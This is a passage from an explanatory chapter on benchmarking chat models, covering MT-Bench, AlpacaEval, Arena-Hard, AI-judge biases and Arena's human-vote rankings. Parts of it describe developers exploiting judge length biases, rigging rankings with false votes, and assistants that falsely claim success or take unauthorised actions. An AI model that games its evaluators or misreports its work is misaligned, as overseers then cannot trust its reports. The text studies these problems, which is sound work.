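| 4.8 million tokens | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| 370 million tokens | 6.00 | 47.1 |

Training on about 3,000 conversations doubled the model's MT-Bench score but barely changed its knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Training on 77 times as much text added almost ten points on MMLU and almost nothing on MT-Bench. GPT-4's MT-Bench scores mostly reflected whether a model answered in the manner of an assistant, which a model can learn from a small dataset.

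MT-Bench stopped being useful for ranking strong models because their scores were too close together. GPT-4 already scored 8.99 out of 10 in 2023. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that among 20 leading models, only 22.6% of pairs (43 out of 190) had MT-Bench scores whose 95% intervals didn't overlap. Yet the MT-Bench ranking of those models had a correlation of about 0.90 with a ranking based on human votes. A test can correlate well by getting the rough order right, even if it can't separate neighbouring models.

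### AlpacaEval and the length correction

AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed opponent, called the *baseline*. With ten models, including the baseline, this takes nine comparisons instead of 45. The baseline was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. For each of 805 instructions, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimated the probability that the other model's answer was better than the baseline's. A model's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

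Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that developers could change this win rate just by asking a model for more or less detail. Each cell gives the original win rate, then the rate after a correction for length:

| Model | Concise answers | Normal answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
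| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's answers when prompted to write at length appeared to beat its usual answers 64.3% of the time. Claude 2.1 with the same prompt appeared to be much better than GPT-4 without it.

The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of equal length. It begins with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on instruction $x$ from three terms:

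$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is the baseline. Their answers have lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The tanh function levels off, so making an already long answer even longer has little effect. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

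Suppose, as an invented example, that the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0 and $\phi$ is 0.9. If the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.69. The total is then 0.29, which gives the model a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting off answers on instructions where the model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the corrected score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small unless the data clearly support a larger value.

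Correcting for length raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. But because the correction is a regression on length, it treats useful detail the same as padding.

AlpacaEval stopped being useful for ranking the leading models partly because they overtook the baseline. In early 2024, Claude 3 Opus had the highest corrected score after the baseline itself, at 40.4%. By late 2025, Olmo 3 Think 32B, a much smaller open model, scored 74.2 in Ai2's tests. Win rates bunch together near the top, so an improvement that takes a model from 50% to 64% would take one already at 90% only to 94%. Developers can still use AlpacaEval to compare versions of their own model, as Ai2 did throughout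 its work on Olmo 3.

### How Arena-Hard works

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard in 2024 to better distinguish between strong models. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the voting platform now called Arena. After removing duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text, they sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each quality it had from a list of seven, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge or having several parts. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with a low average, then took two prompts from each of 250 topics.

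The judge compares each answer with the baseline's, in both orders, and chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. Li and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the 1,000 verdicts per model into a score, and estimated its confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the verdicts. This cost about $20 per model and separated 87.4% of the pairs among the 20 leading models.

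They also extended the length correction to formatting. The regression includes differences in answer length and in the density of headings, bold text and lists. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B for more detail, its uncorrected score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but its corrected score fell slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. When they asked for more formatting, the corrected score fell further, to 34.9. The formatted answers may have been worse, or the correction may have been too large.

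Version 2 replaced the prompts and the baselines. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes two parts: 500 hard prompts from real users (mostly open-ended software and maths problems) and 250 creative-writing prompts. In its results, OpenAI's o3-mini scores exactly 50.0, with no interval, on the hard prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores exactly 50.0 in creative writing. A baseline scores 50 by definition, so these two models are the baselines.

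A model's two scores aren't on a common scale because the opponents differ. With the style correction, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 51.1 on the hard prompts and 75.7 in creative writing, while o3-mini with more reasoning scores 66.1 on the hard prompts and 55.5 in creative writing. The intervals extend about two points either way on the hard prompts and almost three in creative writing, which has half as many prompts.

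### Open models on version 2

Chang and colleagues report Arena-Hard v2 scores for six open models of similar size. Amazon measured the scores for four of the models and copied those for the other two from public sources.

| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | – | copied |
| Rufus-Air | 89.1 | 53.0 | Amazon |
| Qwen3.5 (122B) | 75.2 | – | copied |
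| Nemotron 3 Super | 74.5 | 61.5 | Amazon |
| Z.ai's assistant | 55.0 | 60.3 | Amazon |
| INTELLECT-3 | 54.6 | 45.4 | Amazon |

If Amazon kept the usual baselines, Rufus-Air's win rates are 89.1 against o3-mini and 53.0 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only version 1 of the benchmark used an early GPT-4 as the opponent.

Rufus-Air, Z.ai's assistant and INTELLECT-3 share a base model, so post-training accounts for the differences between them. On hard prompts, Rufus-Air is far ahead of the other two, which are level. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn two models' scores against the same opponent into a prediction for a direct match. Rufus-Air's odds against the baseline are 8.2 to 1 and Z.ai's assistant's are 1.2 to 1, so Rufus-Air should beat Z.ai's assistant about 87% of the time. A direct comparison would be more reliable, because one model's answers may be especially good at exposing the weaknesses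 in another's.

Scores from different papers are harder to compare. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports creative-writing scores on Arena-Hard v2 with GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline. Changing the baseline alone can shift a score considerably. If one baseline beats another 60% of the time, a model that scores 50% against the weaker one should score 40% against the stronger. *SPARD* also cites a 98.6% correlation with human rankings for version 2, but Li and colleagues measured that figure on version 1, after correcting both the AI verdicts and the human votes for style.

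### How much the judge changes the ranking

Li and colleagues ran version 1 with several judges and compared each judge's ranking of the 20 models with the human one:

| Judge | Correlation with human ranking | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.77 | 83.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 0.97 | 89.5% |

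All four judges separated models about equally often, but two of them ranked the models noticeably differently from people. So a judge can give clear and repeatable results that are wrong. These judges are now old, and the differences may not be the same size with current ones. But an Arena-Hard score should still be reported with the name of the judge, and a developer who has tried only one judge can't know how much the result depends on that choice.

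Whoever runs the comparison also chooses the judge's instructions. *Behind Aggregate Scores (2026)* gives the defaults for Arena-Hard. The judge has to write its own answer first, compare both answers with it, correct any mistakes, and then consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise. If a request is ambiguous, the judge should treat a clarifying question as more helpful than an answer based on a guess. A model trained to always attempt an answer would therefore lose points that it might keep with a different judge prompt. The study varies the criteria, whether the judge must write out its reasoning, and whether an additional note on scope precedes the material, giving eight sets of instructions for the same task.

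Having the judge write its own answer first can help it catch wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of these problems on its own. This fell to 6 of 20 when GPT-4 solved the problem first, and to 3 of 20 when it did so in a separate step, without seeing the two answers, and was then given its solution as a reference.

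### Position, length and family

AI judges can favour an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then asked AI judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. An early Claude model favoured the first in 75%. The test exaggerates the problem, because the answers were so similar that even people might have struggled to choose. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers warn that a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate.

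Current judges may do much better or worse than these early ones, but developers can measure position bias without running more comparisons, since they already have the verdicts for both orders. If the judge gives conflicting verdicts on 22 prompts, and on 18 of them it picked whichever answer came first, it leans towards the first position. Swapping the order keeps this bias from favouring either model, but those 22 prompts still don't show which model is better.

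*Length.* Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained lists by repeating each list in other words. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. In the AlpacaEval experiment, with a newer GPT-4 as the judge, asking a model for more detail raised its win rate by 14 points. A judge that rarely prefers obvious padding can therefore still overrate elaborate answers. Correcting for length and style reduces this effect.

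Judges may also favour answers from models made by their own developer. This is hard to measure, because a high score could be deserved. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early Claude model gave its own answers one about 25% higher, but they had too little data to tell whether this was bias.

Later studies of this bias adjust for the quality of the answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.5 and a rival's 7.8, while independent raters give them 8.2 and 7.8. Of the judge's 0.7-point lead, 0.4 reflects quality and 0.3 is unexplained favour. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes this adjustment with a statistical model. After the adjustment, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and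 Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the preference for their own answers was equivalent to a score difference of about 0.02. A bias of that size matters only when two models are very close, as leading models often are.

One possible cause of self-preference is familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links the preference to how predictable a text is for the judge, and text like a model's own is more predictable to it. The paper also cites a finding that judges favour models that behave like the judge, regardless of who made them. Many open assistants learned from answers written by Qwen, DeepSeek or GPT-OSS models, so a judge may favour an assistant from another company because the two learned a similar style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores changing answer style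 and post-training data to reduce self-preference in open-ended tasks.

The most practical remedy is to use judges from several model families. When Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the preference for OpenAI's models shrank and the ranking came closer to the human one. Combining judges doesn't remove the faults they share. Researchers have also shown that answers with no useful content can achieve high win rates on tests of this kind.

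### When similar judges train and test a model

These biases become more serious when the model was trained against a similar judge. Suppose one judge is used for training and another for testing, and both prefer an answer with bullet points to an equally good one without them 60% of the time. Training against the first judge only teaches the model to use bullet points everywhere. The second judge then gives the new model a 60% win rate over the old one. With enough prompts, this gain is statistically significant even though the answers are no more useful.

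AI judgments are often used to train chat models as well as to compare them. GPT-4.1 judged half of the main preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, and the reward model behind Rufus-Air's gains on Arena-Hard learned largely from labels by language models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses AI judges to train its models and Arena-Hard v2 to test them. The judge can also help choose the questions. GPT-4 Turbo did both for the first Arena-Hard, although Li and colleagues got a similar improvement in the benchmark when Llama 3 70B rated the prompts instead.

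A high correlation with human rankings doesn't rule out the problem, because those correlations come from models that mostly hadn't been trained to score well with that judge. Length may be a fair sign of quality only until developers train for it. When Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, the models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, while proprietary models generally rose. This is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, perhaps unintentionally, since many of them used AlpacaEval to guide their work.

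A gain can be real even when the judges used for training and evaluation share preferences. Both may prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, for example, so training against one should also raise the win rate under the other. To estimate how much of a gain is real, a developer can keep a judge from an unrelated model family out of training and model selection. If the new model's win rate is 65% under the usual judge but 54% under the unrelated judge on the same answers, much of the improvement may reflect the usual judge's particular preferences. People can then compare the answers in a sample of pairs on which the two judges disagree, which is more informative than comparing random pairs.

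## Comparing many models by human votes

Arena is a website where anyone can ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. It uses the votes to rank several hundred models. Users keep bringing new prompts, and many different people judge the answers, whereas AI-judged benchmarks such as Arena-Hard reuse a fixed set of prompts and depend heavily on the choice of judge.

LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, opened the site in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The first ranking, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered nine models and used 4,700 votes. Three months after the launch, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reported about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses, fewer than three per address. By March 2024, LMSYS (2024) had collected over 800,000 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9.24 million votes and 427 models.

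### From votes to scores

1. A user types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models.
2. The user reads the two answers side by side, without the models' names, and votes for one of them or for a tie.
3. The site reveals the names. According to Contrary Research, a firm that writes reports for investors, Arena ignores any vote cast after this point.
4. Arena fits a score for every model to all the votes together.

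The first rankings used Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts two players' scores after every game, so the result depends partly on the order of the games. Arena now uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the scores that make all the recorded votes as probable as possible, whatever their order. It keeps the Elo scale, on which the probability that model $A$ beats model $B$ is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

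Fitting ratings to all the votes together allows comparisons between models that were never paired directly. If X wins 60 of 100 votes against Y, and Y wins 60 of 100 against Z, each rating gap is about 70 points. X should then lead Z by about 141 points and win about 69% of the votes between them. This prediction fails if users' preferences form a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

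In Arena's table of 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1527 points. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site that republishes the ranking every week, reports a score of 1488 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With a 39-point lead, Gemini should win 55.6% of the votes between the two, excluding ties.

### Intervals and ranks

To estimate how much of a score is luck, Arena repeatedly draws random samples from the votes and fits the scores again, as Arena (2026) indicates beside its charts. A simple formula gives roughly the same answer. When a model wins about half its votes, one percentage point in its win rate is worth about 7 points on the Arena scale. With $n$ votes, the 95% interval therefore extends this far on either side:

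$$1.96\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}\times 695\approx\frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,262 votes, the formula gives an interval of ±10.4 points, and the published interval is ±10. For Kimi K3's 44,364 votes, it gives ±3.2, and the published interval is ±4. Assuming the two published intervals are independent, Gemini's lead over Kimi K3 is between about 28 and 50 points, so its expected share of the votes between them is 54% to 57%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain that lead, but it could easily explain Gemini's 7-point lead over the second-place model.

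Ranks are less stable than scores because many models have almost the same score. Arena also publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model. In one earlier list, Kimi K3 ranked 23rd, with a range from 14th to 32nd.

A model's rank can also fall while its score stays the same. In mid-October, Kimi K3 was 16th with 1488 points, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026). Five weeks later, it had the same score but was 22nd, mainly because new models had entered above it. Its score and rank were unchanged the following week, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

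### Where the open models stand

Four of the highest-ranked open-weight models in the week to 22 November come from Chinese companies. IT之家 gives the scores for the first two, and Arena gives the scores for the other two. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Developer | Score | Expected share of votes against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1488 | 44.4% |
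| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 1482 | 43.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1481 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1458 | 40.2% |

Closed models had a much larger lead in 2023, which Tunguz, an investor who charts the best open and closed models on Arena, describes as enormous. After DeepSeek-R1 was released, the two groups scored nearly the same for almost a year, until new closed models moved ahead again in 2026.

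A highly ranked model can be hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot published the weights under its own licence. Z.ai and DeepSeek use the permissive MIT licence for their models near the top of Arena's lists.

Arena also ranks models separately for particular kinds of work, and a model's position can differ greatly between rankings. No OpenAI model is in the top 15 for everyday chat, but four are in the top ten for building the visible part of websites. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, developers voting on Arena preferred it to every leading American model for this website work, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). By late November it was 22nd in that ranking with 1659 points, 165 behind the leader, which should win 72% of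 the votes between the two.

### Human votes and the AI judge disagree

Four of the open models that Chang and colleagues compared with Rufus-Air on Arena-Hard v2 also have a place on Arena. The AI judge's results and the human votes look very different:

| Model | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena rank out of 427 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | 227 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 74.5 | 218 |
| Z.ai's assistant (GLM-4.5-Air) | 55.0 | 206 |
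| INTELLECT-3 | 54.6 | 222 |

The model with by far the highest score from the AI judge has the lowest rank among voters. Based on the Arena-Hard scores, GPT-OSS-120B should beat Z.ai's assistant about 88% of the time, but the two are probably close to even in Arena's votes. In the earlier list, ranks 206 and 227 were 24 points apart, which corresponds to the higher-ranked model winning 53% of the votes.

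The overall Arena ranking covers whatever people type, while Arena-Hard consists mainly of software and maths problems, and Amazon didn't measure GPT-OSS-120B's Arena-Hard score itself. Even so, a 35-point lead under an AI judge evidently doesn't guarantee any lead among ordinary users. Arena's changelog has no entry for Rufus-Air up to late October 2026, so its high Arena-Hard score hasn't been checked against Arena's human votes.

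The Olmo models' results also depend on the kind of test. Extra reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3.1 Think 32B's maths and instruction-following scores but lowered its AlpacaEval score. The model also ranks below the earlier version in Arena's human votes, at 312th compared with 290th. Olmo 3.1 Instruct ranks above both, at 257th.

### Style control

Users may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Arena's *style control* estimates how much these features affect the votes and removes their effect from the scores. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry regression:

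$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k\phi_k\,d_k\Big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $d_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. The regression estimates the strengths and the feature weights $\phi_k$ together from all the votes. Arena then ranks the models by strength alone.

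Suppose model M wins 60% of its votes against N but usually writes longer answers. Odds of 60 to 40 have a logarithm of 0.41, which is a lead of 70 points. If the extra length accounts for 0.30 of this in the regression, 0.11 remains. M's lead shrinks to about 18 points, and it would be expected to win 53% of votes against N if their answers were equally long.

In an early-2025 copy of the ranking on Hugging Face, a preview of xAI's Grok 3 was first without style control and third with it. Style control seems to raise Kimi K3's rank instead. Kimi K3 was 23rd in the earlier list, which had no style control, and 16th in the default ranking in mid-October, even though several strong models had joined by then, which would normally push a model down. This comparison is rough because the two lists come from different dates.

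Style control, like the length correction in AlpacaEval, can't separate useful formatting from pointless decoration. Its weights also depend on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on web search answers differently from votes on chat, and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for the search ranking while it studied the problem.

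Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. From March 2026, it turned 10% of ordinary chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into comparisons between two randomly selected models. Users tended to favour the answer on the left. They also tended to favour models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, perhaps because the new answer matched what came before. Arena added a term for each bias and began counting these votes in its ranking in May. Counting them also changed what the ranking measures, because these conversations contain longer and harder prompts and more programming.

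### Testing in private

In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities argued that Arena's rules had distorted the ranking. Arena ranks Cohere's own language models, so the company had an interest in the ranking, but much of the criticism is based on Arena's own records.

Their main complaint was that a few large developers could privately test several unnamed versions of a model before its release, see how each scored, and publish only the result they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

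Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the highest one probably had a lucky error. For normally distributed errors, the table gives the expected inflation, first in standard errors and then in Arena points, using the formula for a model that wins half its votes:

| Versions tested | Inflation in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
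|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 7 points |

If 27 identical models each received 1,000 votes, chance alone would make the highest-scoring one appear 22 points better than it is. In the November ranking, only 25 points separate the first model from the eighth.

New votes after the release remove this inflation, because the lucky errors don't repeat. But if the 27 versions really differ, the developer also learns from private testing which one Arena's voters like best, and that version will keep scoring well. Choosing it amounts to optimising a model against the voters, with the same risk of over-optimisation as with a reward model.

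The researchers also objected to how Arena distributed its data. A developer sees the prompts that users send to its models, so a company with many models in frequent comparisons learns more about what Arena's users ask. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena also showed closed models more often and removed fewer of them.

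To test how useful the data are for training, they fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. This shows that training on Arena prompts helps on a test built from similar prompts, but the model may not gain as much in human votes, because Arena-Hard uses an AI judge.

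### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 that same April. Its announcement gave the mid-sized model, Maverick, an Arena score of 1417, which would have put it in second place. According to a note in the announcement, the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable weights were from a different version.

Users soon noticed that the two versions behaved differently. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, cheerful answers full of emojis. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised. It also added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd. By November 2026, with many newer models above it, Maverick was 260th, three places below Olmo 3.1 Instruct.

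Random error can't explain a fall of 30 places. Meta had tuned the experimental version for the kind of conversation that wins votes, so its high score may have accurately measured what voters liked, but that score didn't apply to the model Meta released. A developer who chooses an open model by its Arena score should check that the name and version on the list match the files available for download.

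### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it wasn't treating a company unfairly if a competitor chose to submit more. It said the practice helped both developers and users, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of inequality, since a small open project can't easily produce 27 versions of a large model.

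The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models. LMArena, as Arena was then called, claimed that nearly 41% of its comparisons involved an open model. This is compatible with the critics' 29.7%. Each comparison has places for two models, so if 41% of comparisons involved an open model, open models filled between 20.5% of the places (if they were never compared with each other) and 41% (if they were only compared with each other).

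In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for models that it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the public version. It warns readers that a score may be partly luck, but developers can still test many versions and release the one that voters prefer.

Arena has also published more of its data. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, and Arena offers its full ranking history as a dataset. Outsiders can use these to study the voters' questions or follow a model's score over time. Developers of frequently shown models still see new prompts before everyone else.

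### How few votes can change a ranking

When two models are close, a small number of votes decides which comes first. For a model with 4,262 votes, changing one vote from a win to a loss lowers the score by about 0.16 points. Gemini 4 Carbon would lose its 7-point lead if about 43 of its votes, or 1%, changed from wins to losses.

Removing votes can change the leading model with far fewer removals if someone picks which votes to remove. Jenny Huang and colleagues at MIT and IBM searched for the smallest number needed. Among about 57,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. In the MT-Bench comparisons, where the labellers were mostly graduate students, it took 83 out of 2,575. These are worst cases that depend on choosing the right votes after seeing the results, and random mistakes would rarely have such an effect. But they show that ranking first can mean very little when the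 runner-up is almost level.

Someone who wants to promote a model can also cast false votes. The site hides the models' names, but a user can ask a model who made it or learn to recognise its style. Rui Min and colleagues found in simulations on past votes that a few hundred false votes could raise a model's rank. False votes between two other models also helped, because all the models' scores are fitted together.

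Arena removes votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. These filters make crude manipulation harder, but a manipulator who votes honestly most of the time would be difficult to detect.

### Who votes

Arena's voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models. Arena publishes much more about their prompts than about the voters themselves. The 140,000 released conversations include information on categories, languages and topics, but this doesn't show whether the voters were, for example, nurses, programmers or pensioners.

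In November 2025, Arena added eight rankings for occupational fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. Arena assigns votes to these rankings by the prompt's subject, not the voter's profession, so a vote in the medical ranking may come from a patient who can't tell which of two diagnoses is correct. Arena also introduced a ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. About a third of all prompts meet its looser standard for "hard" prompts.

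A Meta executive quoted by Simon Willison in *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* complained that tests like Arena are often skewed towards uses that are rare in an ordinary product. Meta had reason to play down the ranking after the Maverick episode, but the complaint is fair, because a company building a customer service assistant can learn more from its own customers' questions than from a general ranking.

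Votes also can't reveal faults that users don't notice. An assistant may claim to have finished a task when it hasn't, or do something the user never allowed. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking for agents based on what users do, such as downloading a file, asking again or correcting the model. In October, it added an index of failures, including unauthorised actions and false claims of success.

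### A company that ranks its customers

Arena began as a university project and became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million that May and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In September 2025, it started selling evaluations to model developers, so some of the companies it ranks now pay it.

This gives Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, for example in its rules on private testing or on how often each model appears. Arena also has a reason to protect its reputation, because its evaluations are worth little if nobody trusts its rankings. Outsiders can use the published data to check part of Arena's work, but they can't see every vote or every private test.

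Scale AI, which supplies training data to model developers, opened a competing ranking called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. The voters come from Scale's own network of contributors. They use the models in an ordinary chat application, which sometimes shows them two answers and lets them pick one or skip the comparison. Since Scale knows more about its contributors than Arena does about its visitors, it can rank models separately by users' language, profession or age.

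This design makes it clearer whose preferences the scores represent, and anonymous visitors can't flood it with votes. However, people who work for a data company aren't typical users either. Scale has its own conflicts of interest, since model developers buy its data and Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025.
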